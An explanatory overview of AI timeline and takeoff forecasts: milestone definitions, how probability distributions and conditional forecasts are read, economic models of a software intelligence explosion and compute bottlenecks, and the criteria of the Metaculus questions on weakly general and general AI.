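# Fast versus slow AI takeoff, and how public forecasts of AI timelines compare

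## AI timelines, takeoff and how forecasts of them are expressed

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability, usually one close to that of people. Takeoff is the period that follows, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Academics, heads of AI companies, forecasting websites, betting markets and research groups all publish forecasts of one or the other, and their dates for what sounds like the same event can be decades apart. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about where AI is going, and partly because they use different definitions and conditions and people often quote only one number from a whole forecast.

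### Timeline and takeoff

A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less, with little visible economic acceleration beforehand. A slow takeoff lasts several years or decades, and the economy visibly speeds up along the way. Either kind could begin early or late. To use invented dates, if AI reached human level in 2030 but did not get far beyond it until 2050, that would be an early arrival and a slow takeoff. If AI reached human level only in 2045 and was far beyond it by the spring of 2046, that would be a late arrival and a fast takeoff, and AI would get far beyond human level about four years sooner than in the first case.

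The term "slow takeoff" is easy to misread as "late takeoff". *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* says its writer confused the two for a long time, partly because Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who popularised the term, expected takeoff to be both smooth and distant.

When AGI arrives and how fast takeoff happens are separate questions, but their answers may be linked. In 2023, OpenAI used a two-by-two grid to compare early and late arrival with slow and fast takeoff, in a passage quoted in the discussion thread *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. Many at OpenAI thought early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest combination. They also thought early arrival made a slow takeoff more likely, because a new system would have less unused computing power to take up at once. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about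 AI takeoff speeds* (2023) found another link through AI's contribution to research. Human-level AI arrives sooner in a model that counts the work AI systems do before they reach that level.

Researchers also measure takeoff in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, reports that "fast" on his scale means minutes to days and "slow" means decades to centuries. Christiano uses economic growth instead. In his slow takeoff, as worded in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, world output doubles over a full four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would bring faster growth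 than any in economic history. Davidson's main measure is the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

Forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff length both depend on how the forecaster defines human-level AI, because takeoff is measured from the point when that definition is met. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same events can therefore publish different numbers for both. The one with the less demanding definition will give an earlier timeline and a longer takeoff.

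### The milestones

Five milestones recur, running roughly from easier to harder. Weakly general AI is the easier of two milestones on the forecasting website Metaculus. It is defined by four tests, none of which involves a robot, so it excludes physical work. The harder Metaculus milestone, general AI, adds a robotics test. In its review *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours criticises the harder definition as both too strict and too lenient. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so the robotics test may delay the milestone until long after AI can do office work or help with science. But the definition does not require a system to complete long projects or have new scientific ideas, and a system could meet it while being unable to do most remote jobs.

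Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work. The exact definition varies, even within one company. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", while its *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Other forecasters reserve the term for AI that matches the best human professionals, a much higher bar than matching typical ones. None of these definitions mentions the cost of running the AI.

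The loose definition of AGI has become awkward now that systems are close to meeting it. In *Broad timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) mentions a *Nature* article from that February which argued that existing AI already counted as AGI. Ord would set the bar a bit higher but grants that the point is debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan sensibly for being inside it and for being above it, but on the way up they may never agree on exactly when they entered it.

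High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is stricter and better specified. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, defined it for the researchers they surveyed as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition includes cost, and "every task" includes manual work such as plumbing. Respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore tasks such as jury service where being human is itself the qualification. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom used the same name for something easier, machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, so a date for HLMI should be given with the survey it comes from.

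Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition specifies the AI's effect but not its capabilities, so transformative AI could arrive before or after HLMI. AI that still fails at some human tasks might transform the economy, or machines might be able to do everything while firms and regulators take decades to let them. Forecasters often quantify the effect, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

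Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) quotes an earlier survey's description of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. There is no agreed threshold for "much", and the definition doesn't cover robots, the AI's price or its use.

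Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it; people use it in ordinary products and work; and its effects show up in productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between stages vary widely. American factories waited two to four decades after they began to adopt electricity for productivity gains across the sector, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

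### Reading a forecast

A careful forecast of a date is a probability distribution. The forecaster divides 100 per cent of the probability among the possible dates, usually leaving some for dates beyond the end of the chart or for "never". For example, a forecast could be represented by ten slips of paper in a hat, each equally likely to be right, marked 2028, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2033, 2036, 2042, 2060 and 2120.

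The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028, because it appears on two slips. The median, with half the probability on either side, falls between 2031 and 2033 and can be taken as 2032. The middle half of the probability lies between the quartiles, 2029 and 2042. The mean, or ordinary average, is about 2044, later than eight of the ten slips, mostly because one slip is dated 2120. Changing that date to 2320 would raise the mean to 2064 without affecting the other figures, and changing it to "never" would leave the mean undefined. Forecasters mostly quote medians for this reason.

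Real AI forecasts have the same lopsided shape, since AI cannot arrive before today but there is no limit on how late it could arrive. Ord's example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher well known for expecting AI early, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Early in 2026, the mode of his distribution was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the central 80 per cent ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a listener who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five, a much narrower range than Kokotajlo's.

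Newspapers have overstated a change in AI timelines by comparing two different statistics. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The year in its title was a modal forecast, and Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028. When the group released a new model some months later, *The Guardian* and others compared the old modal year with the new model's output and reported a delay, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a smaller delay than the newspapers reported. Their figure from the new model was not strictly a median, because it came from running the model once with every input at its median value, which need not give the median of many runs. The group's dates have since moved slightly earlier, according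 to its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

On Metaculus, each member gives a probability distribution, and the site marks the median and quartiles on the chart. The headline figure, called the community prediction, is a median across members that gives recent forecasts more weight. Every question has written resolution criteria that decide when and how it is settled. Metaculus likens these to a legal contract in which forecasters agree beforehand on what will count, and it follows the text even where the question's title suggests something broader. It resolves a question as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

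Sarma and colleagues suspect that tight criteria make forecast dates earlier, because anything specific enough to check tends to be narrower, and so easier, than what most people mean by AGI. Ord raises a different problem with another checkable milestone, AI able to replace 99 per cent of current remote jobs. The forecast date depends heavily on the last few jobs, some of which people may reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons, and those jobs have little to do with whether AI is changing the world. Ord therefore prefers vaguer thresholds, such as AI that could take over if its aims were wrong. One commenter objected that people will argue for years over whether AI has crossed such a threshold. The objections to checkable and to vague thresholds both seem fair, and every public forecast is open to at least one of them.

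### Forecasts with an "if"

Many forecasts are conditional, and people often leave out the condition when they repeat them. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that it arrives by 2040. The conditional median is 2040, but the unconditional chance of AGI by 2040 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The unconditional median is therefore later, in the year by which the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

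Conditions about the world work the same way. Grace and colleagues asked for dates on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so respondents who expected a major war could leave it out of their answers. The condition "if nobody slows development" excludes delays from regulation, and perhaps from shortages of money or chips. A conditional forecast also can't be checked if its condition fails. Metaculus handles this by pairing questions, one for if an event happens and one for if it does not, and annulling the question whose condition isn't met.

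### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, because a single outcome is consistent with almost any probability short of certainty.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70 per cent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50 per cent to every question gets 0.25. The Metaculus community prediction scored 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021.

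These tools are of limited help for AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI is a one-time event with no settled forecasts to draw on, and that a good record on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to it. AI researchers know the subject but are not practised forecasters, while superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) usually lack expertise in AI, and nobody has data showing how to weight the two groups.

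### Kinds of evidence

Sarma and colleagues rate the common signals by how consistent and independent they are. They give high ratings to the general movement of forecasts toward earlier dates and to growth in computing power and investment, and low ratings to specific predicted years. They argue that the direction is trustworthy because surveys, markets and models all moved the same way, but warn that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they were independent. Unusually for a RAND publication, language models wrote most of the review, and the human team directed, checked and revised it. It surveys the literature and adds no new data.

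80,000 Hours compared five groups of forecasters and concluded that each has its own weakness and none is especially reliable. Together, the two reviews suggest roughly the following division of labour.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Which assumptions lead to a fast or a slow takeoff | How likely those assumptions are |
| Metaculus | How practised forecasters change their minds about a precisely worded event | Whether skill on short questions carries over to AGI |
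| Prediction markets | What traders will stake, with quick reactions to news | Much about distant dates, since stakes stay locked up and a few traders can move a thin market |
| Surveys and panels | The range of opinion among people who know the field | A stable date, since wording alone can move the median by years |
| Company leaders' statements | What people who have seen unreleased systems expect | A disinterested view, since early dates help to raise money |
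| Measurements inside AI companies | How much AI already helps with AI research | Whether that help makes AI itself improve faster |
| Models built on trends | What follows if stated trends and assumptions hold | Breaks in the trend, or a firm date where small changes of input move the result by years |

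## Arguments for a fast or a slow takeoff

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and the new machine could design a better one again. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow (quoted in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

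The argument does not specify how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each would take to design. Suppose each machine is 10 per cent better than its designer, but the first redesign takes a year and every later one takes twice as long as the one before. After five redesigns, which would take 31 years, the latest machine would be only 61 per cent better than the original. Much of the later debate about takeoff speed concerns those two quantities.

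### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" is their slang for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities. Hanson expected something like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view, many people would improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention would give other inventors a starting point, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. In this view, no single team would get far ahead of everyone else.

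Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed that an AI that improves AI changes the inventor. Steam engines and computers helped people work, but the human brain that did the inventing stayed the same. In a later technical report, he framed the issue in terms of "cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra thinking ability a system gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted takeoffs by length into fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades to centuries). In a fast takeoff, only preparations made beforehand would help, while in a slow one governments could try a response, see it fail and try another. Bostrom also expressed the speed of improvement as the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Once the system supplies most of that effort itself,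 the effort grows with its ability, and improvement speeds up unless the resistance grows at least as fast.

### Christiano's test

Christiano (2018) argued for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds*. His reasoning was that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI first. That version would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as AGI would bring. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that most of the disagreement is about the years before powerful AGI. He expected weaker AI to have radically changed the world by then, and believed his opponents saw some reason why it would be much less useful. Christiano also wrote in *Takeoff speeds* that "Slower takeoff means faster progress". If superintelligence arrives on a given date,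 AI has larger effects before that date in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

The best-known reason to doubt that weaker versions of AI would matter so much comes from evolution. Human brains are larger than chimpanzee brains but built on much the same plan, and only humans have built cities and spacecraft. A modest improvement in AI might have a similarly outsized effect. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could lag for a long time and then jump. AI companies, by contrast, work directly on making their systems useful, and they sell the weaker versions along the way.

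By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. If output grew by 10, 15, 22, 33, 50, 75 and 110 per cent in successive years, the takeoff would be slow, because output would double over the first four years and would not double within one calendar year until the seventh. If, after decades of ordinary growth, output grew by 3, 4, 6 and 15 per cent and then by 120 per cent, the takeoff would be fast, because output would have risen by only 31 per cent in the four years before the jump.

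Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be much faster than past growth. At 3 per cent growth, the world economy doubles in 23 to 24 years. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* puts the fastest doubling of United States output at about 15 years, and world growth around 500 BC at 0.1 to 0.2 per cent a year, a rate at which output takes centuries to double. A four-year doubling followed immediately by a one-year doubling would quadruple world output in five years, compared with 47 years at 3 per cent growth.

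For the research project AI Impacts, Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for jumps in growth that would count as fast under the test, using longer intervals for periods of slower growth. One near miss began in 1300, when output doubled over 300 years after failing to double in the previous 1,200. He did not count it because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and had then shrunk. The growth after 1300 was also a recovery from disaster, which makes it weak evidence about the effects of new technology.

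Under this test, takeoff speed also depends partly on timelines. If superintelligence is three years away and doubles output within a year of arriving, a four-year doubling cannot come first unless it has already begun. In late 2026, world output was growing far too slowly to double in four years. Anyone who expects superintelligence before 2030 therefore has a reason to expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, whatever they think of his argument about weaker versions.

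### The feedback model

Economists have a standard way to describe research that gets harder as it goes on, and it fills the gap in Good's argument with two numbers. Let S be the level of AI software, so that S doubles when the same computers can do twice as much useful AI work. With human researchers, the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to

L^λ × S^(−β)

where L is the amount of research labour. The return to labour, λ, is usually below 1, because people working side by side duplicate each other's efforts. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The other number, β, measures how much harder ideas become to find. With β = 1, each doubling of S halves the speed at which a given staff can make further progress.

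If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research labour L is proportional to software S, so the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). Each doubling of software then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

Each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before if λ − β = 0.5, and 1.41 times as long if λ − β = −0.5.

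| | λ − β = 0.5 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 4.2 months | 6 months | 8.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| First ten doublings together | 20 months | 5 years | 37 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 6 / (1 − 0.71), or about 20 months, after which the formula gives infinitely good software.

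Real software would run into a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, point out that no program could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top expert. They lower r by a fixed amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling, so progress begins to slow well before then, when r falls below 1. A shortage of computers for experiments, or of anything else the formula holds fixed, could end the acceleration sooner.

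### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from history because it is roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Davidson and Houlden start with computer vision, where the research group Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They raise r to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable models, and then to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. They cut it to 3 because the compute for experiments stops growing in their scenario, and to 1.7 because researchers no longer get ever larger machines on which to find easy improvements. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen as the field matures.

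Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and the median is so close to 1 that one judgement can decide whether it falls above or below 1. For the first adjustment, they had estimates of the multiplier from small machine-learning experiments (1.7) and from studies of human productivity (2.5), and they chose 2. If they had changed only this multiplier, their final estimate would have been about 1.0 with 1.7 and about 1.5 with 2.5.

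Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute more of past progress to compute. AI companies were adding computers for experiments as well as researchers. According to a forum summary of the article, if compute supplies about two thirds of the research input, the return to labour alone is about a third of what it seemed, and r falls below 1. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter for the same reason. They argue that the most valuable experiments are close in size to a full training run, and that companies could not run many more of these than before because full runs were growing too. Ho and Whitfill want to settle the question with experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

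Those estimates of r concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the partial help that AI gives now is already enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or computers. Their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
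- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks;
- the points gained from a given proportional improvement in algorithms, about 6.5 for each unit on a natural-logarithm scale.

The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has been roughly 9 per cent since early 2025, based on engineers' own reports of their speedup, which are probably too high. They also think the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

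Better software can let existing AI run on less compute, or it can let AI do research tasks that only people could do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these two effects separately. The tasks in its model complement each other, so many AI programmers are of limited use if only people can decide which experiments are worth running. A single value of r does not separate the two effects. Davidson and Houlden avoid this problem by starting their estimates at full automation, which leaves open how long people will still be needed for the last tasks.

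### Models of the whole takeoff

Davidson's compute-centric framework, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, covers the period leading up to full automation. It first estimates the gap in effective compute (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) between training AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and training AI that can do all of them. It then estimates how fast the world would cross that gap as companies spend more, chips and algorithms improve, and AI takes over more of the research. The framework's estimate is about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that, according to the review *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. The review compares this result to Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps at the scale of a millimetre but is still too steep to ski down. Smooth progress in AI is therefore not evidence that takeoff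 will last decades.

Davidson and Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, model what happens after full automation. In their scenario, AI replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much research labour, but progress speeds up far less because the copies duplicate each other's work and share the same computers. In a simple version of their model, the extra copies speed progress up 2.8 times and the faster thinking 5.5 times, or about 15 times together. Surveys of AI researchers gave figures between 10 and 28 times. In their simulations, the initial speedup ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, and software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limit.

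The results are expressed in years of AI progress at the recent pace. About half of that progress came from more computing power, which the simulation holds fixed, so achieving three years of AI progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress in that year.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance it happens in a year or less | Chance it happens in four months or less |
|---|---|---|
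| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Much of this speed comes from the initial jump. With the median settings, each doubling of software takes about 97 per cent as long as the last, and r drops below 1 just a sixth of the way to the ceiling. Runaway acceleration occurs only when r starts well above the median and the ceiling is far away. Davidson and Houlden report that Bostrom found a transition of days or weeks plausible and that Yudkowsky allowed for anything from years to seconds. They cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that such an explosion could improve algorithms more than about tenfold. Davidson and Houlden call their own model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in its exact numbers.

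### Can researchers make up for a shortage of computers?

AI companies test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If research needs experiments, even a million brilliant AI researchers could have to wait for a limited supply of computers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

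Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by an elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough research labour can make up for any shortage of computers. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of computers eventually caps the speed of progress, however much labour there is. The explosion condition changes accordingly, as Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out:

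- With σ above 1, r = λ/β must exceed 1, as in the simple model.
- With σ equal to 1, which Davidson and Houlden assume, r multiplied by labour's share of research input must exceed 1. Their published values of r already include this reduction.
- With σ below 1, β must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

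A cap on speed may still be high. Davidson's note gives an example with σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. At that rate, ten years of software progress would take four months. But the cap is very sensitive to σ. If labour and compute have equal weight in the formula, lowering σ to 0.67 reduces the cap to 4 times.

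Critics of the formula imagined a world with today's computers but only one AI researcher, Bob, who has average ability and thinks at a tenth of normal speed. Bob could use the same formula to conclude that no number of geniuses would ever make progress more than about 30 times as fast as he does. The formula takes current staffing as its starting point, but nothing makes that level special. The ratio of labour to compute in AI research has also changed by large factors without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson accepted much of this criticism of the simple formula, but thought it was weaker against a version that counts nearly full-size experiments instead of raw computing power.

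Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, in two ways, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They examined how far the companies shifted from people to computers as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. With compute measured as raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace compute. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

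The second result deserves less trust than its precision suggests. The data contain only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption holds constant the number of frontier experiments, which is the input whose effect they want to estimate. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, not the quarter that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

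If a software improvement halves the computing power needed to train a given model, a company can also run twice as many experiments on models of that kind, so both inputs to research double. An explosion could then happen even with σ below 1. Whitfill and Wu's second version excludes this by assuming that companies use the freed computing power to make their best models bigger, so that a frontier experiment always takes the same share of their machines. The reply that better software allows more experiments works best for research whose findings carry over from small models to large ones.

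AI research may depend more on growing computing power than people once thought. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. In the extreme case, new algorithms would help only as long as companies kept building bigger computers. Another explanation they offer is that researchers found algorithms suited to large computers because they had large computers. An AI that had to work with a fixed stock of computers might find algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

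### Training time, data, factories and adoption

Training a large model can take months, and a new generation of AI researchers cannot start work until it is trained. A company can use part of each software improvement to shorten the next run. If algorithms become four times as efficient, for example, it can train a model with twice the effective compute in half the time. Davidson and Houlden tested a variant in which AI has to be retrained from scratch and some of each software improvement goes toward shortening training, and their broad conclusion still held.

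Data is a harder problem, because AI has improved partly by training on exponentially growing amounts of text and other material, and that growth cannot continue forever. Forethought replies that forecasts of a software explosion extrapolate past software progress, which already includes getting the same ability from less data as well as less computing. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. If he is right, those software trends depend largely on better data, which may run short.

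Rapid improvement might also be limited to some skills. An AI confined to a data centre can check whether a change makes training faster more easily than it can check whether its successor would be better at running a hospital, and it might mostly learn to score well on tests. Forethought answers that an algorithm for learning from few examples would carry over to the outside world, and that the AI could practise on some real tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow, easily checked skills is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Such an acceleration could bring quick advances in mathematics and software while messier work improves slowly.

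Progress outside AI research also needs laboratories, materials and machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses labour's share of research spending to estimate that research effort grows with the 0.7th power of cognitive labour when physical inputs stay the same. A thousandfold increase in cognitive labour would then give about 126 times the research effort, so fixed physical inputs would greatly reduce the gain without setting a hard cap on it. The estimate treats all of human researchers' pay as payment for cognitive labour, although much of their work is physical.

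*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. AI could improve its software, design better chips, and build more factories to make them. The chip and factory loops are slower to start because factories take time to build, but they would relieve the shortage of computers that might stop the software loop.

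Building data centres requires money and permission. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that even small obstacles to selling AI would reduce the revenue available for more computers. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

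Slow adoption can make a takeoff count as fast by Christiano's test, though it is usually an argument for a slow one. A company that uses AI to improve AI does not need hospitals or builders to adopt anything, as long as it can pay for its computers. If most of the economy takes ten years to adopt the weaker systems and the company takes two to develop much stronger ones, the four-year doubling will not have happened when the stronger systems arrive. If those systems then double world output within a year, the takeoff would count as fast.

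## Metaculus forecasts of AGI

When news reports say when "forecasters" expect AGI, they often take the date from one of two Metaculus questions, Anthony Aguirre's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and Matthew Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). In July 2026 the median forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027. In November the median for general AI was 15 April 2030.

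Aguirre wanted to narrow the range of dates that surveys of experts had produced. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) mentions a survey in which half the AI researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, while a fifth thought the chance would not reach 50% until 2100 or later. The middle half of the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI now spans about three years. Some of that precision comes from asking about something simpler, since Aguirre's four tests are much narrower than HLMI.

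### How Metaculus turns forecasts into one date

Anyone can sign up and forecast on Metaculus without staking money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* compares the members to Wikipedia editors, who work mostly for the satisfaction of it, though Metaculus also has yearly leaderboards, medals and some tournaments with cash prizes. Bots forecast there too, but the community prediction excludes them by default.

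On a date question, a member builds a probability curve from up to five overlapping humps and chooses the weight of each. Members can also assign probability to dates beyond the end of the chart. In June 2025, the combined forecast for weakly general AI had 1.7 per cent of its probability after 2200.

A forecast stands until the member changes or withdraws it. Metaculus illustrates this with three invented members forecasting on a yes-or-no question. Alex forecasts 80 per cent and Bailey 60, so the community prediction starts at 70. Cedar joins on the second day with 20 per cent, which lowers the middle value to 60. On the fourth day, after Bailey has withdrawn, it drops to 50, halfway between Alex and Cedar.

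With more members, recent forecasts get more weight. Metaculus takes each member's latest forecast, numbers them from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to

e^√n

On a question with 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 forecasts account for about half of the total weight and the newest 200 for about 90 per cent.

When a question resolves, Metaculus scores each member by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under this rule, members score best on average when they report their true beliefs. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a member who believes an event is 80 per cent likely can expect 28 points on average for forecasting 80 per cent, but only about 21 for forecasting 90. On a date question, the score depends on how much probability the member placed close to the true date, and a forecast spread evenly over the whole range scores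 zero. Metaculus also publishes a "peer score", which compares each member with everyone else on the same question.

### The four tests for weakly general AI

Under Aguirre's criteria, a single system has to be able to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges exchange typed messages with a person and a program and try to tell which is which;
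- score at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the WinoGrande collection. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" is;
- reach the 75th percentile of human candidates on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
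- learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified", so a company can't qualify by combining four specialised programs. It should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or describe what it is doing while it plays the game. The question can resolve through a public demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of Aguirre and two AI experts of his choice.

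By early 2026 some observers thought the game was the only criterion AI had not yet met. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports a list that the business professor Ethan Mollick passed on from the researcher Stefan Schubert. According to the list, GPT-4.5 met the Turing test criterion, GPT-3 the Winograd schema criterion and GPT-4 the SAT criterion.

A strict reader could dispute parts of that list. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's experiment, in which GPT-4.5 did best, used conversations of only five minutes. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. GPT-3 scored close to 90 per cent on the original Winograd schemas, but OpenAI reported that it scored only about 78 per cent on the harder WinoGrande set, where GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent. Later models have very probably met that requirement. GPT-4's SAT score was comfortably high enough, but outsiders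 can't check how many SAT exams were in its training data.

Montezuma's Revenge is difficult for AI because the player must cross ladders, ropes and moving hazards before scoring any points, so trial and error gives little guidance at first. Specialised programs mastered the game years ago, but they needed far more than 100 hours of practice and could not discuss an exam question. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the game and the "unified" rule. Metaculus still listed its own question as open in the second half of 2026 because nobody had shown that one system could pass all four tests.

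### The four tests for general AI

Barnett's question also requires a single unified system, but its tests are harder. The wording of the first three conditions below comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a copy of the page from February 2026. The coding condition appears in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a betting market that uses the same criteria.

| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
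|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No accepted demonstration |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions | No accepted demonstration |
| Average at least 90 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects | Met |
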